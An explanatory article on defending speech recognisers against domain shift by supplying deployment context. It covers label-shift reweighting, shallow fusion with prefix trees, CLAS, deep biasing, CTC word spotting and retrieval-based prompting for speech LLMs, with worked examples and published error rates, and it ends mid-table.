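# Giving models context about where they are used, as a defence against domain shift

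## What is domain shift, and how could telling a model about its setting help?

Domain shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason why models that did well in testing make mistakes in use. Speech recognisers, the programs that turn recorded speech into text, often face it because every workplace has its own names and jargon. *ProfASR-Bench* (Piskala, 2025) gives a medical example in which the recogniser hears "hydralazine", a drug that lowers blood pressure, in a clinical instruction and writes the similar-sounding "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, so the transcript orders the wrong drug.

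Pharmacists make the same mistake. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors, has heard of mix-ups between these two drugs for decades, according to Pharmacy Times' *Lookalike Drug Names Lead to Decades of Confusion* (2020). One man with a poison ivy rash took hydralazine, the blood-pressure drug, for a week before his wife noticed that the tablets looked different. In another case, emergency staff caught the error because the patient's prescription was for anxiety, which hydralazine does not treat. The column's first recommendation is that prescribers write the drug's purpose on the prescription, since most pairs of drugs with easily confused names have different uses.

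Writing down the purpose adds a fact about the situation that settles which name makes sense, though the names themselves are still just as easy to confuse. We can help models in the same way, by leaving the weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged and supplying information about the setting, called the deployment context, when the model runs. This usually takes much less work than collecting new recordings and retraining, but whether it helps depends on what has shifted.

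### Three forms of domain shift

Here x is the input, such as a recording or a photograph, and y is the correct answer, such as a transcript or a label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, classifies domain shifts by which part of the relation between x and y stays the same.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to answers stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained only on daytime pictures and then used at night. The brightness and contrast are new, but the correct label for a car is still "car".

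In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then used on a population with some other, unknown proportion. The proportion of sick people changes, but a sick person's measurements look the same as they did in training.

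In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a doctor who dictates "five hundred milligrams" may want "500 mg" in one clinic's notes and "500 milligrams" in another's, and the audio doesn't show which.

In practice, moving a model from one place to another tends to mix all of these. A second hospital has different microphones, accents, common diagnoses and spelling habits. Zhao warns that people name the shift and then forget to check whether the part they assume is stable really is, although every remedy depends on that stability.

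Domain shift can make a model much less accurate. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, ran MedASR, a speech recogniser for doctors' dictation, on mock consultations between doctors and patients, and its error rate was 42.8%. The consultations were unlike dictation but not unusually hard, since two general-purpose recognisers had error rates of about 20% on the same recordings.

### Three kinds of context

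The simplest kind of context is a list of words that are likely to be spoken. Engineers call this a bias list, and contextual biasing means using it to make the recogniser more likely to output those words. *Contextualized Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Le, Jain and colleagues, 2021) used two kinds of real list at Facebook. For a voice assistant, the list held the user's contact names, 876 of them on average. For public videos, it held words from the title and description, about 11 per video. Most entries on a long list are not spoken in any one recording, and these unspoken entries are distractors.

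A second option is to use facts about the situation, such as where the model is running, the time, who is speaking and what the conversation is about. These facts can supply a situational prior, meaning the probability of each answer before anyone examines the input. They can also go to the model as ordinary prose, such as a sentence naming the speaker's profession. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) notes that several commercial speech services have separate inputs for word lists and free-text descriptions.

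Retrieved context is text that a search finds for the case at hand and adds to the model's input. For example, Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe an AI scribe at their Amsterdam hospital that records a consultation and drafts the note. Because the scribe can read the patient's chart, it can match a spoken "diuretic" to the documented prescription, furosemide 20 mg once a day, which the recording alone would not identify. Even with the chart, the scribe still mishears words. Meijer and de Jong saw it write the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient reports no fun.

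*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider family of methods to which all of this belongs. In these methods, a system uses information about the current case to specialise its parameters or its computation before it predicts. Deployment context covers the methods in which the parameters stay fixed.

### How context changes a probability

A standard model estimates p(y|x), the probability of answer y given input x. This estimate reflects the mixture of settings in the training data. A user in one setting would rather have p(y|x,c), where c is the context. Piskala expresses a recogniser with context this way, and Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, do the same with a word list as c.

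The two quantities differ only when the input leaves some doubt. Knowing the ward adds nothing if the recording is clear enough to identify the word, but it may show which word was said if the recording fits two.

For label shift there is an exact rule for how much it should decide. Bayes' theorem breaks the model's estimate into parts:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the answer is before anyone looks at the input, and p(x|y) is how probable this input is if y is the right answer. Write the equation once for the training data ("old") and once for the setting of use ("new"). Suppose that p(x|y) is the same in both. It then cancels when one divides the new equation by the old, and what remains, as Saerens and colleagues show, is

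p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) · p_new(y) / p_old(y)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To compute the right-hand side, we multiply the model's probability for each possible answer by the ratio of that answer's frequency in the new setting to its frequency in training. We then scale the results so that they add up to 1. This adjusts the model's predictions without changing the model.

In the drug example, with invented numbers, the recogniser gives hydroxyzine a probability of 0.7 and hydralazine 0.3. Each name made up 0.5 of the mentions of the two drugs in its training data. On this ward, which treats high blood pressure, hydralazine makes up 0.95 of the mentions and hydroxyzine 0.05.

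- Hydroxyzine: 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.07
- Hydralazine: 0.3 × 0.95 / 0.5 = 0.57

The two results add up to 0.64, and dividing each by 0.64 gives 0.11 for hydroxyzine and 0.89 for hydralazine. The transcript now has the right drug, although the recogniser's model of how each name sounds hasn't changed.

Among recordings on this ward that are as ambiguous as this one, about 89 in 100 contain "hydralazine", and the rule gets all of those right. It gets the other 11 wrong, because the speaker said "hydroxyzine". The rule would choose "hydroxyzine" only if the recogniser's own probability for it exceeded 0.95. The rule therefore makes fewer errors in total but concentrates them on unusual patients, such as one with an itch on a blood-pressure ward. Errors caused by the context are called over-biasing.

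The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. Classifiers are often over-confident, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out, so their probabilities need calibrating first. This means adjusting them until answers with a stated probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Suppose the recogniser had given hydroxyzine a probability of 0.97 when 0.7 was justified. The same ward frequencies would then raise hydralazine only to 0.37, and the wrong drug would stay in the note.

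Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on a small neural network trained on two classes in equal numbers. On test sets where one class made up only 10% of the cases, correcting with the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. The gain was 0.2 points when the classes were at 40% and 60% and, as expected, zero when they were equal. When the new frequencies are unknown, their procedure estimates them, corrects the outputs, uses the corrected outputs to improve the estimate, and repeats. It needs only unlabelled inputs from the new setting, and it reached 93.6% on the 10% test. The data were artificial and p(x|y) stayed fixed by design, so these results show how well the correction can work when its assumption holds.

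The assumption is often doubtful for speech. It requires "hydralazine" to sound the same on the ward as it did in the training recordings, but a noisy room or an unfamiliar accent changes the sound. The clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* complained of misspelled names of less common medicines, and they attributed errors in terminology to accents and unclear audio. Ward frequencies may still help to choose between words that are almost equally likely in such a recording, but they cannot make the audio clearer, and the probabilities that go into the rule may already be wrong.

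### From audio to a transcript

Two drug names are few enough to reweight individually, but a recogniser has to choose among all possible transcripts. There are far too many of those to reweight one at a time, so the calculation takes a different form.

The recogniser first turns the audio into numbers. In the Google system that McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, used, the software measures the energy in 256 frequency bands every 20 milliseconds and bundles the measurements into one long vector per 60 milliseconds of sound. A neural network, the encoder, converts these vectors into an internal representation. Another part of the network then builds the transcript out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this system has 10,000 of them. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the audio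 and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole transcript:

p(Y|X) = p(Y₁|X) · p(Y₂|Y₁,X) · p(Y₃|Y₁,Y₂,X) · …

where X is the audio and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the tokens.

Taking the single best token at each step is quick, but an early mistake then spoils everything after it. Most systems can use beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial transcripts, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the best. Futami and Kawahara (2026), in *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, keep five. Beam search can still lose rare names. "Hydralazine" is probably several tokens long, and if its first piece scores badly, the correct transcript drops out of the beam before the later pieces can raise its score. Using information about the ward after the search is then too late, because the correct transcript is no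 longer among the candidates. Le and colleagues are concerned about an even earlier failure, in which the network gives a rare word so little probability that a bonus during the search cannot make up for it.

McDermott and colleagues carried the reweighting rule over to this setting. They used two language models, which estimate how probable a piece of text is without any audio. One had learned from the recogniser's own training transcripts and stands in for p_old(y); the other had learned from text in the new domain and stands in for p_new(y). At each step of the search the score of a token is

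log p_old(token | audio, earlier tokens) + a · log p_new(token | earlier tokens) − b · log p_old(token | earlier tokens)

plus a small constant that controls length. With a = b = 1 the language-model terms are the rule itself in logarithms. The assumption carries over too: the two domains must be "acoustically consistent", as the paper puts it.

The recogniser was trained on about 190,000 hours of YouTube audio. Its error rate was 11.3% on YouTube and 17.5% on voice searches. Reweighting lowered the voice-search error rate to 12.5% without training the recogniser on any voice-search recordings. Shallow fusion, which adds the new language model without subtracting the old one, lowered it only to 14.5%, so subtracting the old model helps.

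McDermott and colleagues kept a and b equal and tried different values on a tuning set. The error rate was 18.0% with no reweighting, 13.1% at half strength, and 16.3% at full strength. Under Bayes' theorem, full strength should work best, so the better result at half strength suggests that at least one of the ingredients (the recogniser's probabilities, the language models, or the claim of equal acoustics) was only roughly right.

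Futami and Kawahara found that domain shift still affects newer speech recognisers, despite the knowledge of text in the large language models they contain. Their Japanese system, trained on talks about everyday topics, got 4.8% of characters wrong on such talks and 13.9% wrong on academic presentations. Reweighting reduced the second figure to 12.5%. It also reduced the share of words that an English system trained on audiobooks got wrong on company earnings calls, from 11.2% to 9.0%. The Japanese improvement closes only about a seventh of the gap, whereas the Google correction closed four fifths. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in acoustics, and some from academic talks being harder to transcribe, but the published comparison cannot separate the two.

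Both teams also had plenty of text from the new domain; Google's had 21 million transcripts. A hospital ward that wants drug names transcribed more accurately may have only a list of those names.

### Counting the errors

All the English error rates above are word error rates (WER). The WER is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted relative to a correct transcript, divided by the number of words in that transcript. Futami and Kawahara's Japanese figures use characters instead of words.

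WER can be misleading because it weights every word equally. In the mock consultations that Behling used, medical terms make up 2.7% of the words, so a recogniser could miss all of them and add less than three points to its WER. Le and colleagues therefore split WER into B-WER, the error rate on words in the bias list, and U-WER, the error rate on all other words. An inserted word counts towards B-WER if it is on the list and towards U-WER otherwise. A good method lowers B-WER while leaving U-WER roughly unchanged.

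Keyword precision is the share of listed words in the output that the speaker said, and keyword recall is the share of listed words the speaker said that appear in the output.

A single sentence can show all five. Suppose the bias list is furosemide, hydralazine and nebivolol, and a doctor dictates, "stop furosemide and start hydralazine twenty five milligrams at night". The recogniser writes, "stop furosemide start hydroxyzine twenty five milligrams at night nebivolol". It has dropped "and", replaced hydralazine with hydroxyzine, and added nebivolol, which is on the list but which the doctor didn't say.

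| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 3 errors / 10 words | 30% |
| B-WER | 1 substitution + 1 insertion / 2 listed words | 100% |
| U-WER | 1 deletion / 8 other words | 12.5% |
| Keyword precision | 1 correct / 2 listed words in the output | 50% |
| Keyword recall | 1 correct / 2 listed words spoken | 50% |

On real recordings, a recogniser can have a low overall WER and still get many rare words wrong. Huber and Waibel ran Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, on YouTube clips that each contained at least one rare word, without giving it a word list. The overall WER was 5.8%, but it was 48.1% on the rare words and 5.0% on all the others.

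Behling's results for MedASR show the opposite. The dictation recogniser had an error rate of 42.8% on consultations overall but 24.5% on the medical terms in them, level with the general-purpose systems. The change of setting had worsened its recognition of the ordinary talk around those terms. Behling counts a name of several words as one unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" is a complete miss.

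One weakness of B-WER is that the list decides which words count, so two B-WER figures are comparable only if they come from the same recordings and the same lists. Researchers often build those lists from the correct transcripts and add random distractors, which guarantees that the words the speaker needs are present. Le and colleagues point out that real lists may lack those words.

Recall can likewise be high while precision is low. Huber and Waibel used a speech LLM (a large language model that takes audio and a written prompt together) to check whether the speaker had said each word on a recording's bias list. On company earnings calls, it correctly kept 813 words, missed 54 and wrongly kept 1,569. Recall was therefore 93.8%, but precision was 34.1%, with nearly two words wrongly kept for each one correctly kept.

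## How does a speech recogniser use a list of expected words?

A word list is too short to train the second language model that McDermott and colleagues used, so recognisers instead usually give every word on the list a bonus that is set by hand. This method needs few resources and often works well, but it has weaknesses, and most later methods are designed to fix one of them.

### Adding a bonus during the search

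Shallow fusion chooses the transcript with the highest combined score:

y* = argmax [ log P(y|x) + λ log P_C(y) ]

Here "argmax" means the transcript y that makes the bracket largest. The first term is the recogniser's score for y given the audio x. P_C is the contextual language model, and λ sets its weight. *Deep Context* (Pundak, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula in this form. With a bare word list, the second term amounts to a fixed bonus for each listed word in the transcript.

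Suppose someone has a contact called Kaity and says "call Kaity". Katie sounds the same but is the more common spelling, so the recogniser gives "call Katie" a score of −1.1 and "call Kaity" −2.3. These scores are natural logarithms of probabilities of about 0.33 and 0.10. A bonus of 1.5 for the listed name raises "call Kaity" to −0.8, so the recogniser chooses it.

Adding 1.5 to the logarithm of a probability multiplies the probability by about 4.5. Under the reweighting rule, that would be the right adjustment if "Kaity" were 4.5 times as common in this person's calls as in the training data. Nobody knows that ratio for each contact, so engineers usually choose one bonus for the whole list by trying several on recordings with known transcripts. In *Unifying Global and Near-Context Biasing in a Single Trie Pass* (2024), Thorbecke, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues combined a list of names with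 a small language model and tried bonuses from 0.5 to 2.0. They chose 1.5 for names that the language model didn't contain, and 0.5 on top of the language model's own contribution for names that it did.

The timing of the bonus matters as much as its size. Pundak and colleagues compared three options on synthetic recordings of people asking for songs, where the word error rate without a list was 20.9%. Adding the whole bonus at the end of a word lowered the error rate only to 19.0%, because a word that has already dropped out of the beam can't receive it. Adding it at the first word piece gave 16.5%, but this also favours any other word with the same beginning. The best option, at 9.4%, was to add a small bonus at every piece and subtract the total if the word turned out not to be on the list.

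To do this quickly, the software stores the list as a prefix tree, or trie, in which words with the same beginning share a branch. Le and colleagues illustrate it with the names Joe, Joey, Kaity and Karl. If the recogniser splits Kaity into "Ka" + "ity" and Karl into "Ka" + "rl", the tree has one branch for "Ka" that divides in two. With the bonus of 1.5 spread evenly, a transcript that reaches "Ka" gains 0.75, and one that continues with "ity" gains another 0.75. "Katie" also begins with "Ka", but "tie" isn't on the tree, so it loses the 0.75 and its score returns to −1.1. The tree needs a mark wherever a name can end, since "Joe" is both a full name and the start of "Joey".

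A failed match may still contain the start of another listed phrase. Thorbecke and colleagues handle this with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, a standard text-search method. After a mismatch, the algorithm continues from the longest ending of the text so far that could begin a listed phrase, instead of restarting at the top of the tree.

Shallow fusion requires no training, and a longer list need not slow it down much. In the implementation that Le and colleagues used, looking up the next permitted pieces takes the same time however long the list is, and building the tree takes time proportional to the number of word pieces in it. Other implementations scale less well. The one used in *A Neural Model for Contextual Biasing Score Learning and Filtering* (Huang and Wang, 2025), which was designed for graphics processors, tracks the match with each phrase separately, so its computation grows in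 proportion to the number of phrases.

The main thing an operator can adjust is the bonus. Huang and Wang tried values from 0 to 7 per token on LibriSpeech, a public collection of read audiobooks, with 1,000 distractors on each list. These are their results on the harder part of the development data:

| Bonus per token | B-WER (listed words) | U-WER (other words) | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
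| 3 | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Raising the bonus to 5 improves recognition of the listed words with almost no harm to recognition of other words. Above 5, the harm outweighs the gain. The best value will differ between recognisers and lists, so the operator needs some transcribed recordings from the new setting to find it.

Tuning leaves two problems unsolved. Every listed word gets the same bonus, however well it fits the audio. And a bonus large enough for the recogniser to output the very improbable words that concern Le and colleagues also puts other listed words into transcripts where they don't belong. Both problems arise because the recogniser computes its probabilities without using the list.

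### Feeding the list into the network

Pundak and colleagues, at Google, gave the network the list as a second input. They started from Listen, Attend and Spell, a recogniser that encodes the audio and then writes the transcript one character at a time. Their version, Contextual Listen, Attend and Spell (CLAS), has an additional small network that turns each phrase on the list into a vector, which is a row of numbers. At each step of writing, the model computes

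uᵢ = v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂d + b)

αᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

where hᵢ is the vector for phrase i and d is the current state of the part that writes the transcript. Training sets the values of v, W₁, W₂ and b. The first line scores how relevant each phrase is at this moment. The second turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the third uses the weights to blend the phrase vectors into one vector, c. This calculation is called attention. The blend then goes into the prediction of the next character, together with a similar summary of the audio.

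Most of the time the speaker is not saying anything on the list. CLAS therefore has one extra entry, h₀, which stands for "no bias". When the model puts the weight on this entry, it transcribes much as it would without a list.

All these parts are trained together, in this case on about 25,000 hours of speech. For each batch of recordings, the software builds a new list of phrases of up to four words, taken from the transcripts of about half the recordings. The model learns from the other half to ignore the list when it isn't relevant. The software also inserts a marker after each listed phrase in the training transcripts. The network can predict the marker only by using the list, so it has to learn to use the phrase encoder. Because the lists keep changing, the trained model can accept names that weren't in its training data, and there is no bonus to tune.

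CLAS worked very well on short lists. On synthetic requests to call a contact, with an average of 75 names per list, its word error rate was 7.9%, compared with 17.7% for shallow fusion and 28.0% without a list. On requests to talk to a chatbot, where the average list had 3,255 names, the CLAS error rate was 14.0%, worse than using no list (10.8%) and much worse than shallow fusion (5.2%). The shallow-fusion figures are somewhat optimistic because the team tuned λ on the test recordings.

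Pundak and colleagues suspect that the blend becomes meaningless when it mixes thousands of vectors, many of them similar. The vectors for "talking pal" and "talkative ai" had a correlation of 0.6, compared with an average of 0.2. They therefore switched a phrase on only after its opening words had appeared in the transcript, so "flashcards" became available after "talk to pharmacy". At most 225 phrases then shared the same opening, and the error rate fell to 7.4%. Adding a shallow-fusion bonus lowered it to 5.6%.

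### Putting the prefix tree inside the network

A prefix tree already does something close to switching phrases on by their openings. In the trie-based deep biasing of Le and colleagues, the network receives a row of zeros and ones showing which word pieces the tree allows next, instead of comparing its state with every phrase. Each piece in the recogniser's vocabulary has two entries in the row, one for whether it can start a listed word and one for whether it can continue the current word. After "Ka", the "continue" entries for "ity" and "rl" are 1. A trained layer converts the row into a vector, which the recogniser combines with its information about the audio and the text so far.

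The tree has no weights of its own, so changing the list only requires rebuilding the tree. The recogniser and the layer that reads the tree need to be trained together. Le and colleagues trained them with 400 to 800 distractors per list. They also deleted each spoken word from its list 40% of the time and blanked the whole row 10% of the time, to keep the model from depending too heavily on the list.

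The lookup stays fast on long lists, but the benefit shrinks when a list is much longer than those used in training. Le and colleagues added the same module to a language model and tracked the probability of one rare word, "platterbaff". Putting the word on a short list raised its probability sharply, but as the list grew, the probability fell back to its level without a list. The probability was also lowest for the first piece of the word and rose for later pieces, which makes sense because a long list allows many first pieces but few ways to continue. The shallow-fusion bonus is the same for every piece, so it gives more help at the start. This may be why the two methods together did better than either alone.

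Deep biasing still leaves the network to work out how a row of permitted pieces should change its output. Sun, Zhang and Woodland (2021), in *Tree-Constrained Pointer Generator for End-to-End Contextual Speech Recognition*, built a more direct route. Their component uses attention to compute a second probability distribution, limited to the pieces that the tree allows plus an "out of list" option. It then mixes this with the recogniser's distribution:

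P(y) = (1 − g′) · P_model(y) + g · P_tree(y)

g′ = g · (1 − P_tree(out of list))

The number g, between 0 and 1, controls how much the list counts, and the network recomputes it for every token. The correction in g′ returns the "out of list" share to the recogniser, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

Here is the Kaity example again, with invented numbers. After "Ka", the recogniser gives "tie" a probability of 0.60 and "ity" 0.05. The tree distribution gives "ity" 0.7, "rl" 0.1 and "out of list" 0.2, and g is 0.6. Then g′ is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and

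- "ity": 0.52 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.45
- "tie": 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.31

The listed name wins, and it would still have won if the recogniser had given "ity" a probability of only 0.0001, because nearly all of the 0.45 comes from the tree. Shallow fusion would have needed a bonus of about 8.7 to get the same result. Mixing the distributions therefore deals with the very improbable words that worried Le and colleagues.

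Sun and colleagues trained the component together with the recogniser. At each step it examines only the pieces that the tree allows, so it ran as fast with 5,000 distractors as with 1,000. The network sets g, so there is nothing to tune, but the operator also has no simple way to reduce the biasing if a list causes problems.

### Making each phrase a single token

All of these methods assemble a name from pieces. Sudo, Fukumoto and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Automatic Speech Recognition with Dynamic Vocabulary*, point out that "Nelly" may become "N" + "el" + "ly", a sequence so rare in training that the model gives it a very low probability. They instead add the whole name to the recogniser's vocabulary as one new token for as long as it is on the list.

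An encoder converts each phrase into a vector vₙ. At each step, the model scores the phrase with

score of phrase n = (A u) · (B vₙ) / √d

where u is the decoder's current state, A and B are trained linear layers, and d is the length of the vectors. It puts these scores next to those of its 5,000 ordinary tokens and converts all of them into probabilities together. "Nelly" then competes as a single option, and the transcript can't lose it halfway through. If the model chooses it, the phrase vector also serves as input for the next step, as an ordinary token's vector would.

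The recogniser and the phrase encoder must be trained together, on transcripts in which a single token replaces each randomly chosen phrase. The ordinary training objective is enough. The trained weights don't depend on the number of phrases, so the operator can swap in a list of any length. Each phrase has to be encoded once and adds one score to compute at every step.

Sudo and colleagues also used an adjustable weight, μ. Before the scores become probabilities, the software multiplies the exponential of each phrase's score by μ, which is the same as adding log μ to the score. This works like the shallow-fusion bonus, except that a phrase receives it once instead of piece by piece. They set μ to 0.8 in a model that processes whole recordings and to 0.01 in one that transcribes live. Both values are below 1, so they penalise the listed phrases. Without the penalty, the first model produced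 those phrases slightly too often.

Changing the recogniser in this way can affect its accuracy when there is no list. With an empty list, the dynamic-vocabulary model had a word error rate of 3.2% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, compared with 2.6% for the baseline. CLAS, however, did better than the plain version of the same recogniser when given no phrases, with a word error rate of 6.4% on voice searches compared with 6.9%. An operator who expects to run the system without a list sometimes should therefore test that case separately.

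### Looking for the listed words in the audio

People who download a finished recogniser usually can't retrain it, so they have to use shallow fusion, which needs a slow beam search to work well. In *Fast Context-Biasing for CTC and Transducer ASR models with CTC-based Word Spotter*, Andrusenko, Laptev and colleagues (2024) found a faster method that also leaves the recogniser unchanged.

It relies on a common type of output layer called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of audio, or frame, a CTC layer gives a probability to every token and to a "blank" that stands for no new token. The quickest way to get a transcript is to take the most probable token in each frame, merge repeats and delete blanks. This greedy reading considers no alternatives, so it often misses rare names. The frame probabilities may nevertheless contain good evidence for them, and the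 word spotter searches there:

1. It builds a prefix tree of the listed words that also allows for blanks and repeated tokens.
2. At every frame it starts a new candidate, since a listed word could begin anywhere, and extends the existing candidates along the tree. A candidate's score is the sum of its log-probabilities plus a bonus for each token. The software drops candidates that fall too far behind.
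3. When a candidate reaches the end of a word, the spotter records its score and its first and last frames. Where candidates overlap, it keeps the best.
4. It compares each remaining candidate with the word that the greedy transcript has at the same place, and replaces that word if the candidate scores higher.

The last step checks for false matches. For example, if "cuda" (NVIDIA's programming platform) is on the list, the spotter may detect it when a speaker says "cloud", because the two words sound a little alike. The greedy word, "cloud", should then have the higher score and stay in the transcript.

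A CTC layer makes its prediction for each frame of audio without using the words already transcribed, so its output doesn't depend on whether a name is likely to come next. Andrusenko and colleagues think this is why their method did better than shallow fusion on words with unusual pronunciations, such as "kubernetes". Shallow fusion can only promote transcripts the recogniser has already proposed.

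Word spotting needs no training if the recogniser has a CTC layer. For a transducer, another common design, it needs a hybrid model trained with both types of output. On seven hours of NVIDIA talks, the greedy reading took 3 seconds without a list, not counting the audio encoder. Word spotting with 100 entries took 15 seconds, and a beam search with bonuses took 179. Word spotting with 1,000 entries took 26 seconds, less than twice as long for a list ten times the size.

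Operators can change the bonus, the weight of the greedy words in the comparison, and the thresholds for dropping candidates. They can also add alternative spellings. The recogniser tended to write "gpu" as three separate letters and "nvidia" as "in video". Listing those forms as alternative spellings of the correct word helped, though each extra form increases the chance of a false match. Andrusenko and colleagues also left out words of fewer than three letters to avoid false matches.

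The original spotter needs the complete recording, so it can't produce live captions. Tsai, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Biasing for Streaming ASR via CTC-based Word Spotting*, adapted it to audio that arrives in chunks. Their version carries unfinished candidates over to the next chunk and outputs text only up to the point where the earliest one began. If a chunk ends after "Ka", which could be the start of a listed word, the system waits for more audio before outputting that part. Spotting and replacing words added processing time equal to 3% to 4% of each chunk's duration on average. They also tried giving listed words bonuses during a greedy reading, which helped less because a word that is outscored at any step can't be recovered later.

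### Word lists for speech LLMs

A speech LLM accepts text along with audio, so the obvious way to give it a list of expected words is to put the list in the prompt. In *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Hou and colleagues (2025) ask for a transcript and then add "These biasing words you may use:", followed by the words. The operator can change the words and the instruction at any time, without access to the model's internals. A prompt can also include pronunciation hints. For these, *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) uses common words that sound like the rare ones.

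In principle, prompting a model with a word list requires no training, but models use lists better after being trained with them. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned their model on two million recordings, with word lists or earlier conversation as context. About half of the lists lacked the spoken word, so that the model would also learn to ignore a list that didn't help.

Long lists cause serious problems in prompts. The language model relates every token in its input to the others, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. Accuracy can collapse well before the computation becomes impractical. Gong, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *BR-ASR*, trained a version of the speech LLM Qwen-Audio on prompts with 20 to 80 words. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, its B-WER was 2.4% with 100 distractors and 32.1% with 500, and lists of 1,000 exceeded the length the model could handle.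 In an example of such a failure from *Beyond Prompting* (Wang, 2026), the speaker complained that PowerPoint had crashed, and the model output names from its list in alphabetical order.

Wang, at Microsoft, therefore kept the list out of the prompt and returned to the bonus. His method, LOGIC, changes the model's logits, which are the scores it gives to all possible next tokens before they become probabilities:

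z′[k] = z[k] + λ if token k continues a phrase on the list

z′[k] = z[k] otherwise

LOGIC applies shallow fusion to a speech LLM, again storing the list in a prefix tree. A language model may split the same name differently depending on what precedes it. "Alex" can be one token with a leading space, one without, or "Al" + "ex", so LOGIC stores several versions of each name. It adds the bonus from the first token onwards, because the first token of a short name can carry much of the information, as a Chinese surname does. If "Alexander" is on the list and a transcript begins with "Alex" but continues differently, LOGIC subtracts the whole bonus that the transcript had gained. This works only while the search still has another transcript available.

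LOGIC needs no training. With 2,210 names on the list, it slowed transcription by only 2.8%, because it changes only the scores of tokens that continue an entry, typically fewer than 100 in a vocabulary of more than 150,000. The operator adjusts λ, and Wang suggests about 0.4 to 0.6 for ordinary dictation and 0.8 to 1.0 when catching a name matters more than avoiding a false one. The method requires access to the logits, so it can't be used with services that accept only audio and a prompt. Like shallow fusion, it has difficulty with very improbable names.

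### Choosing a short list from a long one

Prompts work well when the list is short, so retrieval methods use the audio to pick a few plausible entries and put only those in the prompt.

In BR-ASR, Gong and colleagues represent every phrase as a vector in advance. When a recording arrives, the system condenses it into a vector of the same length and measures its similarity to each phrase vector with a dot product. It then passes the 10 or 50 phrases with the highest values to the recogniser. This requires a recording of someone saying "hydralazine" to have a vector similar to that of the written word. The system learns to do this through contrastive learning, which raises the dot product between a recording and the phrases spoken in it and lowers it for other phrases. Training changes only the small part that condenses a recording into one vector, while the audio encoder and the language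 model come from an existing speech LLM and stay frozen.

Words that sound alike are the hardest to separate, so Gong and colleagues gradually raised the share of sound-alikes among the unspoken phrases during training. In a test on the harder LibriSpeech recordings, with 2,000 distractors, this cut the proportion of sound-alikes that reached the list of 50 from 91% to 58%. The proportion of correct words that reached it also fell slightly, from 99.5% to 99.1%, but B-WER still improved from 7.9% to 7.1%.

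Searching 200,000 phrases took 20 milliseconds on a graphics card and half a second on a single processor thread. To add a phrase, the operator only has to compute its vector. But accuracy falls as the collection grows, because it contains more words that resemble the right one.

The number of entries to pass on, usually called k, is the main setting. Kong and colleagues, at Alibaba, built a similar system for medical terms and for film and television titles. They began with about 600,000 terms and used synthetic speech to find those that the recogniser already transcribed correctly. Removing these left 98,000. On the film and television recordings, increasing k had these effects:

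| Entries passed on (k) | Correct term among them | Terms missing from the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 89.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 93.6% | 15.2% |

A longer shortlist contains the correct term more often, but beyond two entries, the harm from extra wrong entries outweighed this benefit. On medical recordings, the best length was five. Both test sets had only 240 recordings, mostly ones that had proved difficult before, so the exact optimum is unreliable. Kong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the model better at ignoring wrong entries.

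Huang and Wang apply the same idea to shallow fusion. They freeze the recogniser and train an additional decoder that estimates the probability of each phrase given the audio. A phrase's score is its log-probability divided by its number of tokens, which makes long and short phrases comparable. A phrase stays on the list only if it scores at least as high as an empty phrase, which works like the "no bias" entry in CLAS. With 1,000 distractors, about three phrases remained per recording. The scores also set the size of the bonus for each recording. The operator can loosen the threshold to keep more phrases.

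This filter has to check every phrase against every recording, whereas BR-ASR computes its phrase vectors only once. The filter was also no more accurate than a carefully tuned fixed bonus, but it makes the list used during the search much smaller and needs less tuning by hand.

### The methods compared

The choice of method depends first on how much of the system the operator controls. An operator who sends audio to another company's speech LLM can put the list in the prompt, and can shorten it first with a separate retriever. One who runs an existing recogniser can add bonuses for the listed words or, if the recogniser has a CTC layer, use that layer to spot them. The remaining methods require training the recogniser.

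| Method | Training | Effect of a longer list | What the operator can adjust besides the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow fusion | None | Little extra time with a prefix tree; proportional to the list in some versions | Size and timing of the bonus |
| CLAS | Recogniser and phrase encoder together | One more comparison per phrase at each step; fails with thousands of phrases | Opening words that switch a phrase on |
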